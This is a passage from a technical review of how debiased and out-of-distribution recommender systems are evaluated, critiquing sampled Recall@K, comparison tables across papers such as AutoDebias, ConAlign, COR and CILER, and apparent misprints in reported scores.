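| 5 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 90% | 4% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 700 | 10% | Below 0.1% |
| 900 | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Recall@5 therefore mainly measures whether a model puts liked songs in the upper half of the catalogue. Moving a liked song from 100th place to fifth would greatly change what the listener sees but hardly change the score. NDCG@5 is somewhat better because it gives extra credit for first place.

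Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, reach the same cut-off with a theorem. If a model orders $N$ items at random, each liked item has a chance of $K/N$ of being in the top $K$, so the expected Recall@K is $K/N$. In a random sample of $\bar N$ items, the expected recall for the top $\bar K$ is $\bar K/\bar N$. The two are equal when

$$K=\bar K\,\frac{N}{\bar N}=5\times\frac{1000}{10}=500.$$

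By the same formula, the top five of 16 coats corresponds to the top 94 of 300. KuaiRand has about 43 randomly shown videos per user, so the top five corresponds to roughly the top 870 of 7,583 videos.

The theorem averages over every possible ranking, so it doesn't guarantee that the two scores agree for any particular trained model. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked the relationship on KuaiRec, where they could compute recall on the full list. They trained AutoDebias with many settings and computed both scores for each version. Recall@5 on a random sample had a correlation above 0.9 with recall for the top 100 or more items of the full list, but below 0.6 with recall for the top ten or fewer. With larger samples, the strongest correlation was with recall for a smaller number of top items.

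Gao and colleagues had already found a related problem when they released KuaiRec. They hid part of the table and used the rest to compare recommenders that ask users questions. The ranking of the recommenders changed with the share of cells kept, even when the cells were chosen completely at random. Estimating the hidden responses only partly solved this.

### Scoring against the whole catalogue

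The correction that Wang and colleagues propose needs no new data. For each user:

1. Use the model to score every candidate item, including the many items without a random response.
2. Find the score of the item in place $K+1$ and use it as a cut-off.
3. Take the $n$ random items that the user liked, and count the $m$ that score above the cut-off. The estimate of Recall@K is $m/n$.

The final score is the average over users. To see why the method works, suppose a user likes $L$ items in the whole catalogue and the model puts $M$ of them in its top $K$, so the true recall is $M/L$. The $n$ liked items in the random sample are a random sample of all the items the user likes. We therefore expect $nM/L$ of them to be in the top $K$, and dividing by $n$ gives the true recall.

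The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a listener likes 200 songs and the model puts three of them in its top five, so the true Recall@5 is 0.015. If her random sample has two songs she likes, the estimate is zero about 97% of the time and 0.5 nearly all the rest of the time. Across the 48,600 random ratings that Wang and colleagues used for Yahoo! R3, only about 243 would be for a song in the model's top five for the listener who gave the rating.

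The proof also has a gap because the estimate is undefined for users who liked none of their randomly shown items. Leaving those users out gives too much weight to users who like many items.

Wang and colleagues then re-scored five models. One of them, DNS (dynamic negative sampling), trains against items without a positive response that the model currently ranks too high. All the scores are for Recall@5:

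| | KuaiRec, full data | KuaiRec, corrected | KuaiRec, usual | Yahoo! R3, corrected | Yahoo! R3, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0257 | 0.0267 | 0.4859 | 0.0131 | 0.7085 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0266 | 0.0273 | 0.4889 | 0.0095 | 0.6572 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0262 | 0.0267 | 0.4849 | 0.0075 | 0.7195 |
| AutoDebias | 0.0317 | 0.0323 | 0.5181 | 0.0550 | 0.8085 |
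| DNS | 0.0237 | 0.0245 | 0.5288 | 0.0490 | 0.8330 |

DNS scores best on KuaiRec under the usual test but worst on the full data, so a researcher who trusted the usual test would have picked the wrong model. The corrected estimates also rank DNS last, and all are within 0.001 of the true values. All five are slightly too high, but this isn't strong evidence of a flaw because one random sample can shift every model's score in the same direction.

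On Yahoo! R3, both weighting methods have lower corrected scores than plain matrix factorisation. On the usual score, inverse propensity weighting was already below matrix factorisation, but the doubly robust method was above it. The doubly robust method's corrected score is 0.0075, not far above the 0.005 that a random order would get. Both methods slightly beat matrix factorisation on the full KuaiRec data, so the Yahoo! R3 results don't show that weighting is worse in general.

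Nobody has yet applied the correction to a causal representation method in these comparisons. The Recall@5 scores on Yahoo! R3 of 0.784 for iDCF and 0.741 for InvPref are both uncorrected. They suggest that the two methods are better than matrix factorisation at separating the upper half of the catalogue from the lower half. Their leads might hold up at the top of the list, as AutoDebias's does, or disappear, as DNS's does on KuaiRec. Testing this would require only the trained models and the existing random ratings.

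### Learning from the random data

AutoDebias leads both corrected rankings, but it also gets to see some random data during training. *AutoDebias* (2021) splits Yahoo's 54,000 random ratings into 2,700 for training, 2,700 for choosing settings and 48,600 for the test. The method weights the records in the log and fills in values for missing ones, and it learns how to do both from the random ratings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, write this as two nested problems:

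$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}L_{\text{random}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{log}}(\theta,\phi).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the recommender's parameters and $\phi$ for the parameters that set the weights and filled-in values. The inner problem is to train the recommender on the corrected log, and the outer problem is to find the corrections that give the lowest error on the random ratings. Solving both completely would take too long, so the algorithm takes a trial training step, checks the result on random ratings, adjusts $\phi$, and then takes the real step.

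If ratings of randomly shown items in the shop revealed that the model overrates expensive bags for low earners, AutoDebias could give more weight to the few logged cases where a low earner disliked an expensive bag. It could also lower the values it fills in for similar customers.

Li and colleagues add another set of weights, which they choose so that the weighted error on the log matches the average error on the random ratings. They tested several ways of using the same small random sample:

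| NDCG@5 | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, log only | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Matrix factorisation, log and random ratings together | 0.554 | 0.503 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.522 |
| AutoDebias with the extra weights | 0.670 | 0.544 |

Adding 2,700 ratings of randomly shown items to a log of 311,704 ratings makes almost no difference, because the log is so much larger. Training on the 2,700 ratings alone gave the worst results. But using them to decide how to correct the log raises NDCG@5 on Yahoo! R3 by 0.095, a larger gain than iDCF's over matrix factorisation in the iDCF paper's own comparison.

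A few random ratings contain a lot of information about the test because they come from the same distribution. They can therefore help any method that has access to them, even one that uses them only for tuning. iDCF tunes on 30% of the random ratings in Yahoo! R3, which is 16,200 ratings, six times as many as AutoDebias trains on. Tuning extracts much less from each rating than training does, since Zhang and colleagues were only choosing among a few learning rates and penalty strengths. They also gave every method the same validation data, which keeps the comparison fair. But the scores apply to platforms that can run a randomised experiment. A shop with only logged data would have to choose settings using biased data, and might choose worse ones.

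Propensity weighting can depend on random data as well. In one common version, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* sets out, the chance that a rating appears in the log depends only on its value $r$:

$$\hat P(\text{recorded}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{recorded})\,P(\text{recorded})}{P(r)}.$$

Suppose the log covers 2% of all pairs. If five-star ratings make up 30% of the log but only 5% of random ratings, their propensity is 0.3 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.12. If one-star ratings make up 25% of the log and 50% of random ratings, their propensity is 0.01. The log provides both numbers in the numerator, but the denominator, $P(r)$, has to come from people rating items they didn't choose. Zhang and colleagues used random data to estimate propensities for their two weighting methods, and both still did worse than matrix factorisation on all three datasets.

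Random data can also show whether one part of a method works, which a final ranking score can't do. Doubly robust methods predict the model's error for every user-item pair, and Song and colleagues compared those predictions with the actual errors on random ratings. Across four methods and three datasets, between 36% and 48% of the predictions were further from the actual error than zero was. Discarding the less reliable predictions improved the results on every dataset. A similar check is harder for iDCF or InvPref, because nobody can record a user's true confounder or invariant preferences.

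### A comparison from 2026

*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent ranking that includes CausE and KD-Debias, both described earlier. Its own method trains one network on the ordinary log and a second on random data, and feeds the first network's internal representation to the second. A penalty pulls the two networks' representations together, but only for examples where the first network predicts better than the second. Only the second network makes recommendations.

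For Coat and Yahoo! R3, the researchers put half of the random data into the training set. These are some of their NDCG@5 scores on random test data:

| | Trains on random data? | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | No | 0.6844 | 0.7455 | 0.5001 |
| KD-Debias | No | 0.6369 | 0.7517 | 0.5133 |
| CausE | Yes | 0.6863 | 0.7505 | 0.4913 |
| AutoDebias | Yes | 0.6744 | 0.7654 | 0.5376 |
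| InterD, which combines AutoDebias with matrix factorisation | Yes | 0.6939 | 0.7713 | 0.5544 |
| ConAlign | Yes | 0.7066 | 0.7761 | 0.5656 |

KD-Debias, which builds on InvPref, is slightly better than matrix factorisation on Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand, and it beats CausE on both without training on random data. On Coat it scores lowest of all nine methods tested, although it improved on InvPref there in its original paper. The ConAlign paper cites iDCF but doesn't test it, so this comparison doesn't show whether iDCF would still lead. The paper also calls its third dataset KuaiRand-Pure but gives the size of a smaller version with 1,000 users, so there is some doubt about which data the results in the last column come from.

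ConAlign's lead comes mostly from training on random data, which accounts for about five-sixths of its gain on Yahoo! R3. Its first network alone scores 0.7455 there, the same as matrix factorisation. Adding the second network without the penalty raises the score to 0.7710, and adding the penalty raises it to 0.7761. The penalty matters more on ordinary test data, where it raises the score from 0.7774 to 0.7898, just below matrix factorisation's 0.7910.

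Kuaishou now permanently inserts a small number of random videos into its feeds, so this kind of training is realistic for a large platform. In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, ConAlign raised daily users by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%). Completed plays rose by 0.28%, but total watching time did not change significantly.

The KD-Debias result on Coat is one of many disagreements between papers that use the same public data. Here are the NDCG@5 scores of two standard methods, matrix factorisation (MF) and inverse propensity weighting (IPS), in four studies:

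| | Coat, MF | Coat, IPS | Yahoo! R3, MF | Yahoo! R3, IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (iDCF) | 0.552 | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.549 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.625 | 0.635 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ConAlign) | 0.684 | 0.692 | 0.746 | 0.743 |

Matrix factorisation's score on Coat ranges from 0.500 to 0.684 across studies, while the best and worst methods in the iDCF paper differ by only 0.049 on that dataset. The studies set aside different amounts of random data, which changes how many items are in each user's test list, and they may also treat users with no liked items differently. Scores from separate papers are therefore not comparable. The ranking of methods also varies. Weighting beats matrix factorisation on Coat in three of the four studies, but on Yahoo! R3 in only one.

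## Evidence from tests with shifted users, times and places

To measure how well a recommender works when Ana gets her raise, moves house or shops at the weekend, researchers train it on records from before a change and test it on records from after it. Tests with randomly shown items can't measure this. The widest comparison of this kind is in the CILER paper, where Wang and colleagues compare their method with thirteen others on the three datasets built for COR. Users' incomes change in the synthetic data, their spending levels change between weekdays and weekends in Meituan, and their locations change in Yelp.

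### Fourteen models on three datasets

These are the recall scores after the change for six of the models:

| | Synthetic (@10) | Meituan (@50) | Yelp (@50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 0.0572 | 0.0121 | 0.0964 |
| COR | 0.0767 | 0.0368 | 0.1416 |
| CausalDiffRec | 0.0772 | 0.0314 | 0.1198 |
| DR-GNN | 0.0795 | 0.0372 | 0.1411 |
| DT3OR | 0.0820 | 0.0415 | 0.1441 |
| CILER | 0.0882 | 0.0503 | 0.1486 |

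CILER scores highest on all twelve out-of-distribution metrics. It beats the best alternative by 8% to 10% on the synthetic data, 8% to 26% on Meituan and about 3% on Yelp. The twelve metrics are four closely related scores (recall and NDCG at two cut-offs) on each of three test sets, so they provide weaker evidence than twelve independent results would.

Causal modelling doesn't explain the rest of the ranking very well. DR-GNN, which has no causal graph and trains against worst-case distributions, roughly matches COR. On the synthetic data, it roughly matches even the version of COR that was given the true links between income and preferences. Without those links, COR scored 0.0587. DT3OR, which keeps training after the change, beats COR on all twelve metrics.

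CausalDiffRec beat DR-GNN on all four datasets in its own paper. Here, by these scores, it is behind DR-GNN on all three datasets and about 15% below COR on Meituan and Yelp. One possible reason is that in its causal graph the recorded attributes are fixed and a hidden environment changes, whereas in COR's tests the recorded attribute changes. Another is that a competing team ran it on data its developers had not tuned it for.

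### Training for the worst case

DR-GNN uses distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the training distribution $P$. The robust version minimises the highest average loss over every distribution $Q$ close to $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\eta}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

The number $\eta$ limits how far $Q$ may move from $P$. The worst $Q$ multiplies each example's weight by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ gets smaller as $\eta$ grows. Suppose half the shop's customers are low earners with a loss of 1 and half are high earners with a loss of 3, so the ordinary average is 2. With $\tau=2$, high earners get 73% of the weight and the average becomes 2.46, so training puts more emphasis on reducing their loss. This would help if incomes rose, and it doesn't require specifying in advance which variable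 might change.

*Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System* (2024) introduced DR-GNN, which applies this idea to the step in which a model such as LightGCN averages over a user's or an item's neighbours. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that the search for a worst case also puts extra weight on noise. An accidental click, for example, is hard to predict and so has a high loss, but there is nothing to learn from it. The paper adds that DR-GNN's data augmentation somewhat reduces this problem.

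DR-GNN's score on Yelp is puzzling because the method, in its usual form, works from the graph of past interactions and has no input for a user's location. MultiVAE has no such input either, and its Recall@50 there is 0.0365, about a quarter of DR-GNN's. The CILER paper says that methods "use their published input regimes", but it doesn't explain how DR-GNN could almost equal COR without users' locations. The score would be much easier to understand if DR-GNN did receive the locations in some form.

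### Training after the change

DT3OR starts with a model that somebody has already trained and updates it at test time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System*, describe a loop with three main steps:

1. Compute user and item vectors from the latest features and the past interactions, combine them, and sort the results into groups. Each example can belong partly to several groups.
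2. Sharpen these memberships, and train the network to reproduce the sharpened version.
3. Pull together the examples that most clearly belong to the same group, and push the centres of different groups apart.

If $q_k$ is an example's membership of group $k$, the sharpened value is

$$p_k=\frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

With $T=0.5$, sharpening turns a 70/30 split into 84/16. None of the steps uses the right answers, so they make DT3OR's existing group assignments more certain, which helps if the groups are roughly right. But suppose Ana's old purchases and new income together place her 70% among the bargain hunters. Sharpening would raise that percentage, unless what the network learns from other users offsets this.

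The two papers disagree about what data DT3OR uses. The CILER paper says DT3OR uses interactions from deployment, which would be a large advantage. Yang and colleagues list only the latest features and historical interactions as inputs, and say that the true interactions for the test data are unavailable. They say DT3OR has an advantage over COR and CILER because it can keep training on the new features of all the test users together.

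The CILER paper doesn't specify which model DT3OR started from. If it was COR, then DT3OR's lead over COR is the benefit of adding adaptation to a causal model, and the comparison doesn't show that a non-causal method can replace a causal one.

### Nine extra hits on Meituan

CILER's largest percentage gains are on Meituan, which has the smallest test set. Wang and colleagues, who built the three datasets for COR, set aside a tenth of the interactions after each change for testing. Meituan has 6,944 such interactions, so CILER's lead over COR comes to

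$$6{,}944\times 0.1\times(0.0503-0.0368)\approx 694\times 0.0135\approx 9$$

extra correct items in the top 50. Its lead over DT3OR is about six. The calculation is approximate because it pools all the test interactions, whereas recall is usually an average over users, which gives a hit more weight if the user has few test items. At least two-thirds of Meituan's 2,145 users can't have any test interactions at all.

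CILER found about 35 of the 694 items and COR about 26, and whether that gap of nine could be luck depends on how many hits the two models shared. If CILER found everything that COR did, the gap would be strong evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. But if they shared only 13 hits, CILER would have 22 of its own and COR 13, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth. CILER's ten training runs don't settle it either, because repeating the training doesn't add any test purchases.

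The other two datasets are much larger:

| | Test interactions | Recall of a random order | COR | CILER | CILER's extra hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (@10) | 11,237 | 0.010 | 0.0767 | 0.0882 | 129 |
| Meituan (@50) | 694 | 0.007 | 0.0368 | 0.0503 | 9 |
| Yelp (@50) | 9,953 | 0.0007 | 0.1416 | 0.1486 | 70 |

The chance levels are again $K/N$, which is slightly below the true levels because the ranking leaves out items a user has already chosen. On Yelp, even the factorisation machine does over 140 times as well as chance, as we would expect if most of the task is ruling out restaurants in other states. On Meituan, the factorisation machine does less than twice as well as chance, and CILER does about seven times as well as chance.

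The synthetic scores may be close to the best possible, even though they look low. After the income change, each user likes about 112 of the 1,000 items, and about 11 of those are in the test set. The COR paper doesn't say whether the ranking leaves out the other 101. If they stay in, a top ten made up entirely of liked items would contain about one test item on average, for a Recall@10 of roughly 0.09. CILER's 0.088 would then be near the maximum, and this dataset could hardly show whether a newer method is better.

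The Meituan test may also include a shift that neither COR nor CILER was designed for. The COR paper describes the change in users' spending levels as smaller than the changes in the other two datasets, yet Recall@50 falls by 56% for CILER and by 86% for the factorisation machine between weekdays and weekends. CILER assumes that only the mix of recorded features changes, and a small change in spending would not normally cause such a large drop. People may, for example, order from near the office during the week and from near home at the weekend. Such a shift would make COR and CILER's lead on Meituan harder to attribute to their causal assumptions.

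### Popularity, time and exposure

CausalDiffRec and CausalDPO come from overlapping teams, which used different data but built their shifts in similar ways:

| Shift | CausalDiffRec | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yelp and Douban: 20% of interactions, sampled so that items are about equally common | Yelp: same method |
| Time | Food: the latest 20% of each user's interactions | MovieLens: same method |
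| Exposure | KuaiRec: the nearly complete table | Book-Crossing: the latest 20% of interactions, with missing ratings filled in by matrix factorisation |
| Mixed | None | Yelp: 80% popularity shift, 20% time shift |

Zhao and colleagues report that CausalDiffRec beats the next best method by an average of 10.7% on Food, 18.8% on KuaiRec, 22.4% on Yelp and 11.7% on Douban. For CausalDPO, they report an average gain of 17.2%. They state a gain of 24% on MovieLens, but the printed scores give about 16%, and only the lower figure fits the overall average.

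The popularity splits favour methods that discount popularity, as DICE's rebalanced test did. Evening out the test set also takes a larger share of the records of obscure items out of the training data, so what remains is more skewed than the original log. A method doesn't need to infer environments to benefit from this. SimGCL, for instance, adds random noise to LightGCN's vectors and uses contrastive learning to spread them out more evenly. These are the Recall@20 scores from the CausalDiffRec paper:

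| | Food (time) | KuaiRec (exposure) | Yelp (popularity) | Douban (popularity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0404 | 0.1120 | 0.0035 | 0.0049 |
| SimGCL | 0.0414 | 0.1196 | 0.0106 | 0.0167 |
| DR-GNN | 0.0436 | 0.1266 | 0.0076 | 0.0038 |
| CausalDiffRec | 0.0464 | 0.1631 | 0.0120 | 0.0197 |

On both popularity tests, SimGCL achieves about four-fifths of CausalDiffRec's improvement over LightGCN. LightGCN does only two to three times better than a random ranking on these tests, so large percentage gains are easier to get. KuaiRec is better evidence for CausalDiffRec because its test data comes from real users who saw nearly every video, and none of the alternatives gets close to CausalDiffRec's recall.

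The Food result is much less certain. In the same paper's ablation table, CausalDiffRec's Recall@20 on Food is 0.0409, which would put it behind DR-GNN. In the main comparison, its Recall@10 is 0.0281, against 0.0382 for InvCF, a method that separates users' preferences from item popularity. The paper still reports a 5.6% gain on that metric, calculated against DR-GNN rather than InvCF. InvCF's score may be a misprint, since its Recall@20 is barely higher at 0.0392. Either way, CausalDiffRec's lead is smallest and least secure on Food, the only split that was not rebalanced or selected for exposure.

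The time splits are also easier than real forecasting. They hold back each user's latest interactions, so one user's training data can be more recent than another's test data. In the shop, a model could learn about the craze for blue bags from Ana's purchases in June and then predict what Ben bought in May. A single cut-off date for all users would prevent this.

CausalDPO's exposure test has a different problem, because some of the ratings used as correct answers are predictions from matrix factorisation. A model trained on selectively recorded ratings can reproduce the selection bias in its predictions. A recommender could then score well by agreeing with those predictions, even where users would disagree with them.

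CausalDPO's hit rates are very low in absolute terms. With the time shift, CausalDPO puts the right film in its top ten 0.61% of the time, compared with 0.55% for the best alternatives. Ranking the full catalogue at random would give about 0.09%, so the models have learned something, but the difference between them is small.

The mixed test results are hard to reconcile with the others. Four-fifths of the mixed test comes from a popularity split, and CausalDPO's top-ten hit rate was 1.53% on the popularity test alone. With the same model and split, it should score at least 0.8 × 1.53 = 1.22% on the mixture, but it scores 0.53%. Several of the alternatives show a similar drop, which suggests that the researchers used different training data or drew a different popularity sample. CausalDPO's lead in the mixed test is also small for the top ten (0.53% against 0.51%) but large for the top 20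 (1.51% against 0.76%). That would mean it places almost twice as many right answers at ranks 11 to 20 as in the top ten.

### Choosing settings before the change

The COR team chose every model's settings using validation data from before the change. This is realistic, since future data aren't available for tuning, but results on earlier data are a poor guide to which model will cope with the change. On Yelp, COR and the combination of MacridVAE and a factorisation machine had almost the same recall before users moved, but afterwards COR's recall was more than three times that of the combination.

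Tuning this way can also disadvantage methods that look for stable preferences. In the example with the trending badge, a model that relies on the badge would score higher on validation data from December and January than one that relies on colour, even though the badge fails in March. A researcher who followed the validation score would therefore set the invariance penalty too low. Using data from after the change would avoid this, but it would give the method information that a real shop doesn't have.

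The amount of tuning also differed between models. The CILER paper says its authors tuned the alternatives on the same validation data. But for six of the thirteen, including COR, all 72 scores on shifted data match those in the COR paper to four decimal places. Independent training runs would not produce identical scores, so these must be the COR paper's 2022 results. The CILER paper acknowledges copying only the scores on unshifted data. Reusing published scores on the same split is reasonable and saves a lot of computing, but the older models then have only the tuning they received in 2022. CILER's own search covered five families of distributions, up to 20 environment variables and 11 values for each of three other settings.

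At least one of the newer rows probably contains an error. CausPref's reported scores on the synthetic data are 0.0477 for Recall@10, 0.0541 for Recall@20, 0.0674 for NDCG@10 and 0.0941 for NDCG@20. They would fit the pattern of the other models if the last three were in the wrong columns and the correct Recall@20 were 0.0941. That correction would leave the top of the ranking unchanged but raise CausPref's Recall@20 from about half of the factorisation machine's to nearly 90% of it.

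### Several tests called Yelp

Few of these methods have faced each other on the same test. CausalDiffRec's own comparison has ten alternatives but not COR, and CausalDPO's has eight but not COR, CausalDiffRec or DR-GNN. A shared dataset name doesn't help much either:

| Where | Places | What changes | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COR and CILER | 74,722 | The user's location | Recall@50 |
| CausalDiffRec | 13,878 | Item popularity | Recall@20 |
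| CausalDPO | 38,048 | Item popularity | Hit rate at 10 |

CausalDiffRec's 0.0120 and COR's 0.1416 therefore can't be used to judge which method is better on Yelp. The CILER comparison covers both methods, but only under shifts in recorded user features, the setting COR was built for. Running COR and CILER on Food and KuaiRec would be useful too, but both methods need user features that change, and without them COR's intervention would have nothing to act on.

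Most of these tests are also affected by the selection bias of the systems that collected the records. If CILER suggests a restaurant in Michigan that a user would have loved but never found, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake. The synthetic data and KuaiRec avoid this problem because users responded to all or nearly all of the items. A live trial like Spotify's also avoids it, but that trial had no separate group of listeners whose circumstances had changed.
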